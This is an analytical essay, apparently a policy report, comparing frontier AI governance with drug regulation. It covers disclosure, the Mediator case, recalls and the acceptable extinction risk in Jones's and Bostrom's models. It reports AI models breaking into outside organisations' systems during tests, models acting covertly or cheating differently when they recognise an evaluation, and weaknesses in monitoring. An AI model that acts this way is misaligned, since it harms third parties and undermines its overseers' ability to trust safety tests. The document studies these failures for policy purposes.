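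Approval also tends to favour big companies, which can afford lawyers and delays. AI Now, which is sympathetic to the FDA, agrees that the agency's rules have held back competition between drug makers. The danger is smaller for a law that covers only the largest models. These already cost over $100 million to train in 2024, according to *Certified Safe*, and a company with that much to spend can also afford a compliance team. University laboratories and small firms that modify existing models would need an exemption or simpler rules.

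Secrecy can also favour big companies. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the large developers had read the White House's testing framework by September, but most open-source developers had not. A published law would at least let newcomers see what they had to do.

The objection about China is harder to answer. An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and the AI Security Institute estimated that the best downloadable models, many of them Chinese, were only four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability. A 30-day review would use up a small part of that lead, but a 180-day review could use up nearly all of it. During the review, a developer could still work on its next model and let the government and selected companies use the current one for defence, which would make the loss less serious. Congress could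 also require approval for Chinese models sold in the United States, as it does for foreign drugs, but it could not stop people from downloading them.

Other countries might adopt similar rules. Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe once regulated drugs more loosely than the United States but later tightened its standards, though one might have expected the United States to loosen its own instead. China has less reason to follow. European patients gained from safer drugs whatever the United States did, but a Chinese AI developer that waited for approval might lose ground to American rivals. An agreement binding both countries would remove much of that disadvantage if each could check that the other was complying.

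## Does disclosing a risk clear the company that creates it?

A company that fully discloses a risk may still have tested too little or sold a product that does more harm than good. It may also owe money to people it injured, even if it wasn't careless. The table sorts the drug and vaccine cases by the main verdict on each.

| Verdict | Case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Thalidomide: nerve damage | Grünenthal was slow to pass on the reports it received |
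| Concealment | Vioxx | Merck trained its sales staff to steer doctors away from the heart attacks |
| Failure to test | Thalidomide: birth defects | Nobody seriously checked what the drug did in early pregnancy |
| Failure to test | Dengvaxia | Sanofi took too few early blood samples to see which children were at risk |
| Balance | Bextra | It caused rare, sometimes fatal skin reactions and had no proven advantage over its rivals |
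| Balance | RotaShield in the US | Officials would not accept bowel blockages where rotavirus seldom killed |
| No wrong, but a duty to pay | Cutter's polio vaccine | The jury found no negligence, but the vaccine contained live virus |
| No wrong, but a duty to pay | Properly made childhood vaccines | They injure a few people however careful the maker is |

### Mediator

The French company Servier concealed the risks of its diabetes drug Mediator, and those risks outweighed the drug's benefits. Servier sold Mediator from 1976 to 2009, and at least 500 people died of heart valve problems caused by its active ingredient, benfluorex, according to ThePrint. By June 2026, France's public office for medical injuries had received 10,241 claims over the drug, according to Servier (2026).

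The body converts benfluorex into norfenfluramine, which suppresses appetite. Servier's slimming drugs Pondéral and Isoméride, known as fenfluramines, produce the same substance. Doctors later linked those drugs to heart valve disease and high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, both of which can be fatal.

*Mediator° disaster* (2024), published by the drug bulletin Prescrire, translates parts of the 1,101-page appeal judgment. The judgment describes a 1967 note in which a Servier pharmacologist wrote that the research behind benfluorex had aimed at a new version of Pondéral without its side effects. Two years later the company dropped the term "appetite suppressant" and decided to present the drug as a treatment for abnormal blood fats, a market with higher prices and longer courses of treatment. Its researchers had seen patients lose weight but had not shown an effect on blood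 fats.

When Servier applied to sell Mediator in 1973, it left out the studies that dealt openly with appetite and supplied summaries of others with the references to appetite removed. A 1993 study found that normal doses of Mediator and fenfluramine produced the same level of norfenfluramine in the blood. Servier did not volunteer that result when it applied to renew the authorisation in 1997.

The Paris appeal court (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2023) ruled that Servier should have warned regulators, doctors and patients about the lung condition from 1995 and the risk to heart valves from 1997. In 1999 doctors reported two cases in patients who were taking only Mediator. The judges thought Servier should have withdrawn the drug then, since other treatments were available, but the company sold it for another ten years.

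The court convicted Servier of deception and manslaughter, as a lower court had in 2021, and added convictions for fraud and for improperly obtaining the drug's authorisation. It fined Servier's companies €9.2 million and ordered them to repay €415.6 million to health insurers. Jean-Philippe Seta, the company's former second-in-command, received a four-year sentence, with three years suspended and one under house arrest. He and Servier appealed to France's top court.

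Seta had told the judges that Servier seriously misjudged the risk but never meant to hide it, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. Servier could conceivably have made an honest mistake about the earliest lung cases, because those patients had also taken other drugs that might have caused their illness, but that does not explain why the references to appetite disappeared. In a separate civil case, France's top court ruled that even a suspicion of these risks, if seriously documented, obliged Servier to inform patients and doctors, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The German judges in the thalidomide case had reasoned in much the same way.

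Mediator would not have been worth taking even if Servier had been honest about it. After France and Portugal recalled the drug, the European Medicines Agency concluded that it did little for diabetes and that its risks outweighed its benefits. *Mediator° trial appeal* (Prescrire, 2024) argues that regulators would have taken it off the market if Servier had been frank. By contrast, some patients would still have had good reason to take Vioxx if Merck had been frank about its risks.

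Servier knew enough to warn people without a new trial, because Mediator produced the same substance in the body as two drugs with known dangers, and Servier knew this. An AI company that finds a serious fault in one model has similar grounds to warn people about other models it trained in the same way.

### When a warning shifts responsibility

Suppose a doctor tells a man with arthritis that a painkiller doubles his risk of a heart attack but is easier on the stomach. The man has had two bleeding ulcers, so he takes it. If he then has a heart attack, he has little ground for complaint against the company that makes the drug, because he knew the risk, wanted the benefit and could have refused.

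Disclosing a risk clears the company only if the warning reaches somebody who can act on it. Under section 6(d) of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of the Law of Torts* (1998), which updated the summary of American law that contained comment k, a drug company must give reasonable warnings to the doctors who can reduce the harm. If it has reason to know that no doctor will be able to do so, it must warn the patient directly.

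Section 6(c) limits what a warning can excuse. It treats a drug's design as defective if the foreseeable risks are so large compared with the foreseeable benefits that reasonable doctors who knew both would not prescribe it to any class of patients. Since the test assumes that doctors know the risks and benefits, a company can't pass it by adding warnings to the label. Mediator would probably have failed the test by 1999, when doctors had other treatments for the same patients.

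Few drugs would fail this test, because a drug passes if it suits one group of patients. Thalidomide passes because it helps people with myeloma, so a woman harmed by it in pregnancy would have to argue that the warnings were inadequate. Courts applying the rule also don't consider whether the company could have made a safer version, as they usually would for other products. Not every court accepts the rule. Shifton (2002), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts*, quotes one that refused to adopt it because it had "no basis in the case law". Regulators can also be stricter than the rule, as the FDA was with Bextra, which some rheumatologists still wanted to prescribe.

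A general-purpose AI model would easily pass a test like section 6(c), since some group of users nearly always benefits. The test is based on what a doctor would choose for a patient, so it is poorly suited to judging a product that helps its users and endangers other people.

### What AI companies tell the public

The verdict against Servier does not carry over unchanged to AI companies, because their leaders have publicised the danger themselves. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that a number of researchers and leaders in the industry now consider the risk of losing control of AI urgent enough to justify slowing development.

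Anthropic has also disclosed a good deal. Its *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, lists ways its own assessment could be wrong, such as models having stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse that it had not noticed earlier.

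Critics can reply that a company might give a general warning but withhold the details. A drug label that said only "may cause death" would not help a patient decide whether to take the drug. Similarly, a legislator who hears that AI might kill everyone still doesn't know which models have misbehaved, how often, or whether the safeguards caught it.

The best evidence for this reply comes from METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models and companies' safety claims about them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but more because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe than because of its safeguards. After seeing examples missing from the public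 version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Someone who read only the public report would therefore have thought the monitoring was better than it was. But Anthropic did not use its right to veto or redact METR's review, so the public learned of the criticism, though not of the examples behind it.

Anthropic redacted much more in November, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already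 have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't check either judgement against the full evidence.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a better reason than Merck had for its misleading sales card, because publishing how to automate AI research could speed up the race that worries Anthropic, while publishing a drug's heart attack rate creates no similar danger. The redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more. Drug companies keep secrets from their rivals too, but they must show their evidence to the FDA, which can refuse to approve the drug. METR can see some of Anthropic's secrets but has no power to stop a release.

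Outside access has improved. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), in October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and the company could not veto publication of their risk analysis. Companies can also avoid heavy redaction. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR found that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it noted in the text.

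Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence as well as their conclusions. She points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and that good results on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to game them. METR's experience supports her, because it found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

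### An incident found seven months late

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests but had missed some, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). Staff came across the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. The company notified everyone affected, widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, and found no other cases as serious. It published the results on 9 September.

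There is no sign that Anthropic hid the January incident. But it held the record for about seven months without noticing what was in it, so its lapse more closely resembles Grünenthal's failure to follow up pregnant patients than Servier's deceit. Outside review helped before METR read the files, because somebody had to put them in order.

Anthropic's descriptions of the incidents also varied. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Yet the company had also sent Congress a letter, which it later walked back, attributing the incidents to a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, included the letter among his complaints, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*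 (2026) along with Dario Amodei's reply. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better but defended its overall record, citing its strong safeguards against biological misuse and its support for California's AI law, SB 53, when regulation was unpopular.

### What SB 53 requires

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports and to share their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It also protects whistleblowers. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips, another law firm. These deadlines are of little use if the company has not noticed the incident.

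SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, so it would not by itself have made METR's missing evidence public. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer, Bateman and colleagues are more hopeful in *Trust but Verify* (2026). They describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, with companies disclosing what they know and government bodies verifying it. But they agree that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

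*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) does not let the state block a model because its disclosed risks are too high. Lawmakers acknowledged in the bill that transparency would not be enough and that safety would also depend on the developers.

### What is left to judge

Suppose an AI company published everything it knew, including its best estimate that its next model had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe. Nobody could accuse it of deceit, but it could no longer plead ignorance. In law, people are generally reckless if they know of a serious and unjustified risk and take it anyway. The company would therefore still have to show that the risk was justified, which depends on how much good the model would do and whether a safer one could do the same.

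The estimate would also be only as reliable as the tests behind it, and publishing it would not improve those tests. In 1960 Grünenthal could have said truthfully that it knew of no birth defects from thalidomide. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

A warning shifts responsibility only to people who can refuse the risk. A hospital that reads the company's risk estimate can decide not to use the model, but its patients and neighbours would still be exposed to any catastrophe the model caused.

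## Where does the comparison with frontier AI break down?

The comparison fails most clearly for catastrophes. A drug injures its users one by one, so doctors can notice the first cases and regulators can prevent the rest, but a single AI failure could harm everyone at once. AI also differs in kind, not just in degree, in two other ways. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, and a model can behave differently during a test than in use. In most other respects, medicine has faced a milder version of the same problem.

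### Risks to people who never agreed

Some medical treatments endanger people other than the patient, so the danger AI poses to people who never use it differs only in degree from what medicine has faced. Live polio vaccine paralysed a few contacts of vaccinated children but made many other contacts immune. People who never use AI might likewise benefit from medicines it helps to discover, but nobody has asked them whether they accept the danger.

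Xenotransplantation, transplanting animal organs or cells into people, comes closer to posing a catastrophic risk. The patient gets a transplant that may save her life, while everyone else bears a remote risk that an animal virus will adapt to humans and cause a pandemic. In the 1990s researchers found that a virus in pigs' DNA could infect human cells in the laboratory. The FDA suspended trials for five months, according to *Islet Xeno/transplantation and the risk of contagion*. Before restarting, investigators had to rewrite consent forms and arrange to screen the animals and monitor the patients. A later study of 160 patients found no infections.

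A xenotransplant patient can't consent to the risk of a pandemic on behalf of other people. *What does it take to consent to islet cell xenotransplantation?* mentions proposals for "collective" or "community" consent and notes that the community at risk is the whole world. *Challenges in Paediatric Xenotransplantation* asks where the requirement for consent would end, since each patient keeps meeting new people.

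In practice, governments have decided for everyone whether to allow xenotransplantation trials, and not always carefully. In *International Xenotransplantation Association (IXA) Position Paper on the History, Current Status*, Hawthorne, Pierson and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that nobody has systematically consulted the public about these trials. Between 1995 and 2010, procedures took place in 12 countries, nine of which lacked national rules that met international guidelines. An AI company can't ask eight billion people for consent either. It could leave the decision to a public authority that answers to voters, but that would still exclude people in other countries.

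### A hundred injuries or a million

Suppose a million people use a product, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious injury. About 100 will be injured. By the rule of three, there is a 95% chance of at least one case among the first 30,000 users. If doctors recognise the cause, a regulator can add a warning or stop sales in time to prevent most of the injuries.

Now suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the product injures all million users together. The expected number of injuries is still 100, a million divided by 10,000. But there is a 99.99% chance that nobody is hurt and the product's record looks perfect. If the injuries do happen, all million users are already injured by the time the first report arrives.

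When all users share the same risk, having more of them doesn't make a clean safety record more reassuring. A million users then amount to one test of the product, rather than the million tests they would provide if their risks were separate. If the shared risk recurs every year, ten years without a disaster can rule out only an annual risk above about 26%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a disaster.

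The closest medical parallel to a faulty AI model is a contaminated batch, such as Cutter's polio vaccine. The children who received it fell ill at different times, so the first few cases were enough to prompt a recall. Many AI faults can also be caught early and reversed. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users within days. AI failures differ in kind from medical ones only when the worst harm happens before anyone can respond.

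Regulators could look for warning signs instead of waiting for victims. Drug researchers check patients' blood for early signs of liver damage, and AI researchers could track how often models break into real systems or hide what they have done. But researchers know roughly how blood results relate to liver failure, while nobody knows how many small AI incidents would precede a catastrophe, or whether any would. The FDA's suspension of pig transplants may be a better precedent, because the agency acted on laboratory evidence of how a pandemic could start, without waiting for a patient to catch a pig virus.

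### Can anyone take it back?

A company that withdraws a drug has to retrieve it from pharmacies and warn patients who have tablets at home. An AI company can switch off a model on its own computers much faster, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The US government's order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that it had done so by the next day.

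When the Trump administration restricted Claude models, Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow way around its safeguards. Few drug recalls could reach so many people so fast. The recall was also easy to reverse. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported the end of the restrictions on 1 July.

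None of this works for downloaded models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that their safeguards are also easier to remove. A hosted model's abilities can spread too. Fast Company's *You can’t recall AI like a defective drug* cites Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese companies used 24,000 accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude and copy its abilities. Switching off Claude would not have removed any abilities they had copied into their models.

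Live polio vaccine is again the closest medical parallel to a downloaded model, because type 2 vaccine virus kept circulating after countries stopped using it in 2016. But a downloaded model differs in kind, because a copy can sit on a disk for years and still work, while a virus dies out if enough people are immune.

### A product that changes after testing

AI systems are less stable than drugs and depend more on their setting, as *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) points out. This difference is one of degree, since drug makers also change their products. Under the British and EU rules described in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), a company can make slight manufacturing changes by notifying the regulator, but it needs approval before making changes that could affect the drug's safety, quality or effectiveness. The paper suggests a similar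 process for AI models.

It is hard to tell which changes matter. The switch to glass filters seemed trivial to the makers of Salk's polio vaccine, but it may have let live virus through. AI developers also make changes much more often. Anthropic once shipped two major versions of Claude within ten weeks, according to Fast Company.

### A product that can recognise a test

Patients in a drug trial may feel better just because they know they got the new drug, so researchers often hide who got the drug and who got the placebo. AI testing differs in kind because the product itself may react to the test.

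Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which models acted covertly more often after researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a 2026 blog post by peralice, reports a small, tentative experiment in which Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions described the task as a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Adding that description made little difference to the previous version.

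Vishwarupe and colleagues give an example of how a safety claim can fail when a model behaves differently in tests than in real use. Suppose a model schemes against its users in 5% of tests, and the highest acceptable rate is 10%. If the test setting lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the model schemes 25% of the time in real use. Running the same test more often would only measure the 5% more precisely. To detect the difference, testers would have to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary work.

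OpenAI has begun to do this. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that six models behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real tasks, so those tests exaggerated the problem. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. The sentence in peralice's experiment also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the two results may be compatible.

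Anthropic's own audits linked Mythos 5.2's recognition of a test to a choice it made in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company said little about whether those choices made the model look safer. Testers can disguise a test as ordinary work, much as drug researchers disguise a placebo. In an evaluation of a DeepSeek model, this made the model mention tests less often, though such mentions were still not rare, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026).

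### Harm before release

Frontier AI can cause harm before release, but this difference from drugs is also one of degree. Drugs can injure people before they go on sale, as thalidomide did in Merrell's American trial. The mothers in that trial had received the drug, whereas Anthropic's models broke into the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with its tests. A laboratory that grows live polio virus to make vaccine is a closer match, because an escape could infect people nearby before the company had sold any vaccine.

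Governments require such laboratories to contain the virus, whether or not there is a product to approve. Anthropic has since adopted sensible precautions, but it set them for itself. According to 新智元's report, it has promised to hold its test environments to the same security standard as the other systems that run its models, and it wants written safety commitments from outsiders who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards.

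### Benefits measured or promised

Unlike drug companies, AI companies can sell a product without first measuring its benefit, and some of their largest promises are about medicine. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

AI had delivered more modest results by late 2026. Insilico Medicine announced in September that the first patient had received rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, in a Phase 3 trial. The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well, but most drugs that enter Phase 3 go no further.

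AI may speed up drug design more than drug testing. Anthropic has advertised tools that could help researchers design drugs ten times faster. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, by a law professor and a drug developer, responds that a model's prediction is not evidence that a drug helps patients. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, four for design and eight for testing. Designing it ten times faster would cut the total to 8.4 years, not 1.2. The article acknowledges that the FDA could drop some trials when other evidence answers the same question, so testing might become faster too.

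Regulators also sometimes approve a drug for a serious disease on the promise of a benefit. The FDA, for example, can approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours and have the company show later that patients live longer. The gap between measured and promised benefit is therefore one of degree, and AI companies could narrow it by running trials. But even if rentosertib succeeds, it would be weak evidence that a general-purpose model with dangerous abilities is worth its risks, because Insilico developed the drug with specialised drug-discovery software.

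### What still carries over

None of these differences is a reason to spare AI companies the burden of proof that drug makers bear. Proof before release matters even more when surveillance would detect a harm too late, but current tests may not provide it. Anthropic said in June that probably no developer could make its safeguards perfect, and that withdrawing models over narrow flaws would essentially halt new releases. A drug regulator would also accept imperfection if the benefits outweighed the risks.

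Many ordinary AI harms also look like drug side effects. Bengio and colleagues report that tens of millions of people use AI companion apps and that a small share of them show signs of growing loneliness and social withdrawal. If 1% of 20 million users were affected, that would be 200,000 people. Researchers could compare users with similar non-users, as they do for drugs, to find out how much of the loneliness the apps cause.

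*Beyond Training* (2026) recommends drug side-effect reporting as a model for monitoring AI in use. It argues that arms control is a better guide to the training of frontier models, which happens in a few large facilities, than to their use, which is spread across countless small exchanges. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* notes that the FDA analyses companies' data independently and sometimes reaches different conclusions. An AI regulator could do the same only if companies shared their usage records.

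Fast Company's article rejects the drug model in favor of Sam Altman's idea of an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Such a body might help prevent a catastrophe, but it would be unlikely to notice if a popular chatbot made some users lonelier.

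## Can very large promised benefits justify a risk of catastrophe?

Doctors and patients accept more danger in a drug for a deadlier disease. Some economists and philosophers apply similar reasoning to AI and argue that its benefits could justify even a risk of human extinction. Their calculations put the highest acceptable risk anywhere from about 1% to more than 90%, depending mostly on whether AI would greatly lengthen people's lives, whether people could get the same benefits later at less risk, and whether future generations count. Even if the benefits would justify the risk, that doesn't establish who may take it on everyone's behalf.

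### Weaker evidence for deadlier diseases

The FDA normally expects a trial result so good that a useless drug would have at most a 2.5% chance of producing it by luck. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, a 2015 draft, Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo calculated what that limit should be for different diseases.

If the FDA approves a useless drug, patients suffer side effects for nothing, and if it rejects a drug that works, they lose the benefit and some may die. For a trial of a given size, making one mistake rarer makes the other more common. Montazerhodjat and Lo used US data on the harm each disease does to weigh the two mistakes, then calculated how high a chance of approving a useless drug the FDA should accept to minimize expected harm. The limit was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, their example of a terminal illness with no existing therapy, and below 2.5% for prostate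 cancer, which is less deadly. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) later published the analysis in the Journal of Econometrics.

If a trial is large enough to give a working drug a 70% chance of passing under the usual rule, raising the allowed false-positive rate to 27.9% would give the same drug about a 97% chance. More than a quarter of useless drugs would pass too, but a dying patient with no other treatment may lose little by trying one. She can also refuse a doubtful drug, and the FDA can later withdraw it. Nobody could refuse or reverse an extinction, so the argument needs more support before it applies to AI.

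### How much risk would a tenfold rise in consumption justify?

Suppose a new AI would either make everyone much better off or kill everyone. Let *U*₀ be the value of life as it is now and *U*₁ its value with AI's benefits, and count death as zero. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, the gamble has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*U*₁. That is better than life as it is now when

*p* < 1 − *U*₀/*U*₁

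In his working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the economist Charles Jones values a year of life in the United States at around $250,000. That is about six times the $40,000 an average person consumes in a year, which gives a *U*₀ of about 6, in units where a 1% rise in today's consumption adds about 0.01.

Extra money matters less to people who already have plenty, and economists use a number called risk aversion to describe how fast its value falls. When risk aversion is 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When it is 2, the first doubling adds half the well-being that unlimited consumption would add.

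| Risk aversion | Value of life after a tenfold rise | Highest acceptable risk | The same, for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 6 + ln 10 = 8.30 | 28% | Anything short of certain extinction |
| 2 | 7 − 1/10 = 6.90 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/200 = 6.495 | 8% | 8% |

This simplified illustration assumes that consumption would jump at once, that it would otherwise never grow, and that the benefit is certain if there is no catastrophe. If AI had only a 50% chance of bringing the tenfold rise, the 13% would fall to 7%.

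### Jones's models

In Jones's simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year it runs, with a 1% chance of extinction each year. Since a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, a 1% chance of losing it is as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. Running the AI therefore makes sense until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

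With log utility, the best choice is to stop after 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and humanity has run a one-in-three risk of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, the best choice is four and a half years, and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the cost is 12% of consumption and the best choice is to stop immediately. Jones calls the two yearly risks "completely made up" and uses them to show how sharply the answer can change.

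In his second model, the danger comes once, when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly log) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
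| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

If AI only makes people richer and risk aversion is 2 or 3, the acceptable risk is well below the simplified figures, because people would have become richer anyway. Longer lives change the result far more than infinite wealth does. Extra years of life don't lose value as they add up the way extra dollars do, so they can make up for a risk of death. But in the model, halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and AI's medical results so far, such as a lung drug now in Phase 3, are far smaller.

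The answer also depends on how well off people are. At a risk aversion of 2, a year of life for someone who consumes half the American average is worth only 2.5 times their yearly consumption. In the simpler model, such a person would gain from running the AI at a yearly risk of 2%, while the average American would lose.

### Is building superintelligence like risky surgery?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has long warned about human extinction, arrives at a much higher figure in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Bostrom compares building it to a heart operation on a patient who will die without one, since everyone alive is going to die and about 170,000 people do every day. Some critics instead compare it to Russian roulette.

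His first calculation uses the same formula, with years of life in place of utility. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence would then raise life expectancy if the risk of extinction were below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%.

That result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If people had only a 1 in 100 chance of getting them, and otherwise lived out their normal 40, the formula would still justify a 25% risk of extinction. Valuing distant years less also lowers the justified risk. At a discount of 3% a year, one of the rates Bostrom uses, it falls from 97% to about 44%.

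Bostrom also compares launching now with launching later. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and each year of safety research removes a fifth of what remains. Under his basic formula, without discounting, the best wait is about three years, when the risk would be just under 10%. If the risk started below that level, launching at once would be best.

In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. Bostrom therefore suggests moving quickly to that point, then pausing for months or a few years before using the system widely. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as development moving to less careful countries or a temporary pause becoming permanent. He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

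Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, where Jan Kulveit objected that it leaves out the patient's own preferences, since people want happy lives for their children and the world not to end, as well as more years for themselves. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting but concern for parents favours hurrying, and that he had examined only one part of a plausible moral view. Another commenter pointed out that AI could leave people worse off than dead, for instance if a powerful few used it to enslave everyone else permanently. The formula treats death as the worst outcome, so any chance of something worse lowers the acceptable risk.

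The patient in the surgery analogy is also sicker than most people are. Half the world's population is younger than about 31. Few surgeons would perform an operation with a 10% death rate on a 30-year-old whose heart would probably last until she was 75, especially if the operation was getting safer every year.

### What does a year's delay cost?

Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day add up to 62 million a year, about 0.75% of the world's 8.3 billion people. Suppose AI would prevent all those deaths from the day it launched, and that only people alive now count, all equally. Waiting a year is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 10% to 9% would save 83 million lives on average, more than the 62 million lost during the delay, but cutting it from 2% to 1.8% would save only about 17 million.

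Bostrom's formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. To match an average of 40 years of life remaining, he assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but most deaths come in old age and most people are still young. With a death rate of 0.75%, the best wait in the example above grows from three years to between eight and nine, and the risk at launch falls from about 10% to 3%. In practice, the best wait would be somewhat shorter, because death rates would rise as the people now alive grew older.

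Delay does less harm if AI would not prevent every death. If AI prevented half of them, a year's wait would need to cut the risk of catastrophe by less than 0.4 percentage points to be worthwhile. Medicine, with or without narrower AI, might also save some of the people who would otherwise die during the wait. One LessWrong commenter complained that Bostrom had treated this possibility as a side calculation. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait.

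Waiting is also dangerous, because AI that already exists can do harm in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats a month's delay for research as worthwhile when the research removes more future danger than people face during that month. But a company that waits has more computing power when it resumes, so it may then move faster than it would have before.

The best length for a pause is also easy to miscalculate. Houlden extended the model in Jones's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) to cover pauses, then in August 2025 reported an error in his code. In the corrected results, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

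### What if future generations count?

Extinction would also prevent all future births. Suppose there would otherwise be 100 billion, about 750 years' worth at today's rate. Extinction would then mean 108 billion lives lost, while a year's delay would still mean 62 million. Waiting a year would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points, less than a tenth of the earlier figure.

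Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile for this reason. He planned to include future generations in his 2026 analysis too, but left them out to keep the paper from growing, according to the introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on GreaterWrong. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent even if it cares about the future, partly because waiting exposes people to other causes of extinction. The model also implies that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk.

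Jones found that caring more about the future can raise the acceptable risk from AI. With infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, giving more weight to the future cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not lengthen lives. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

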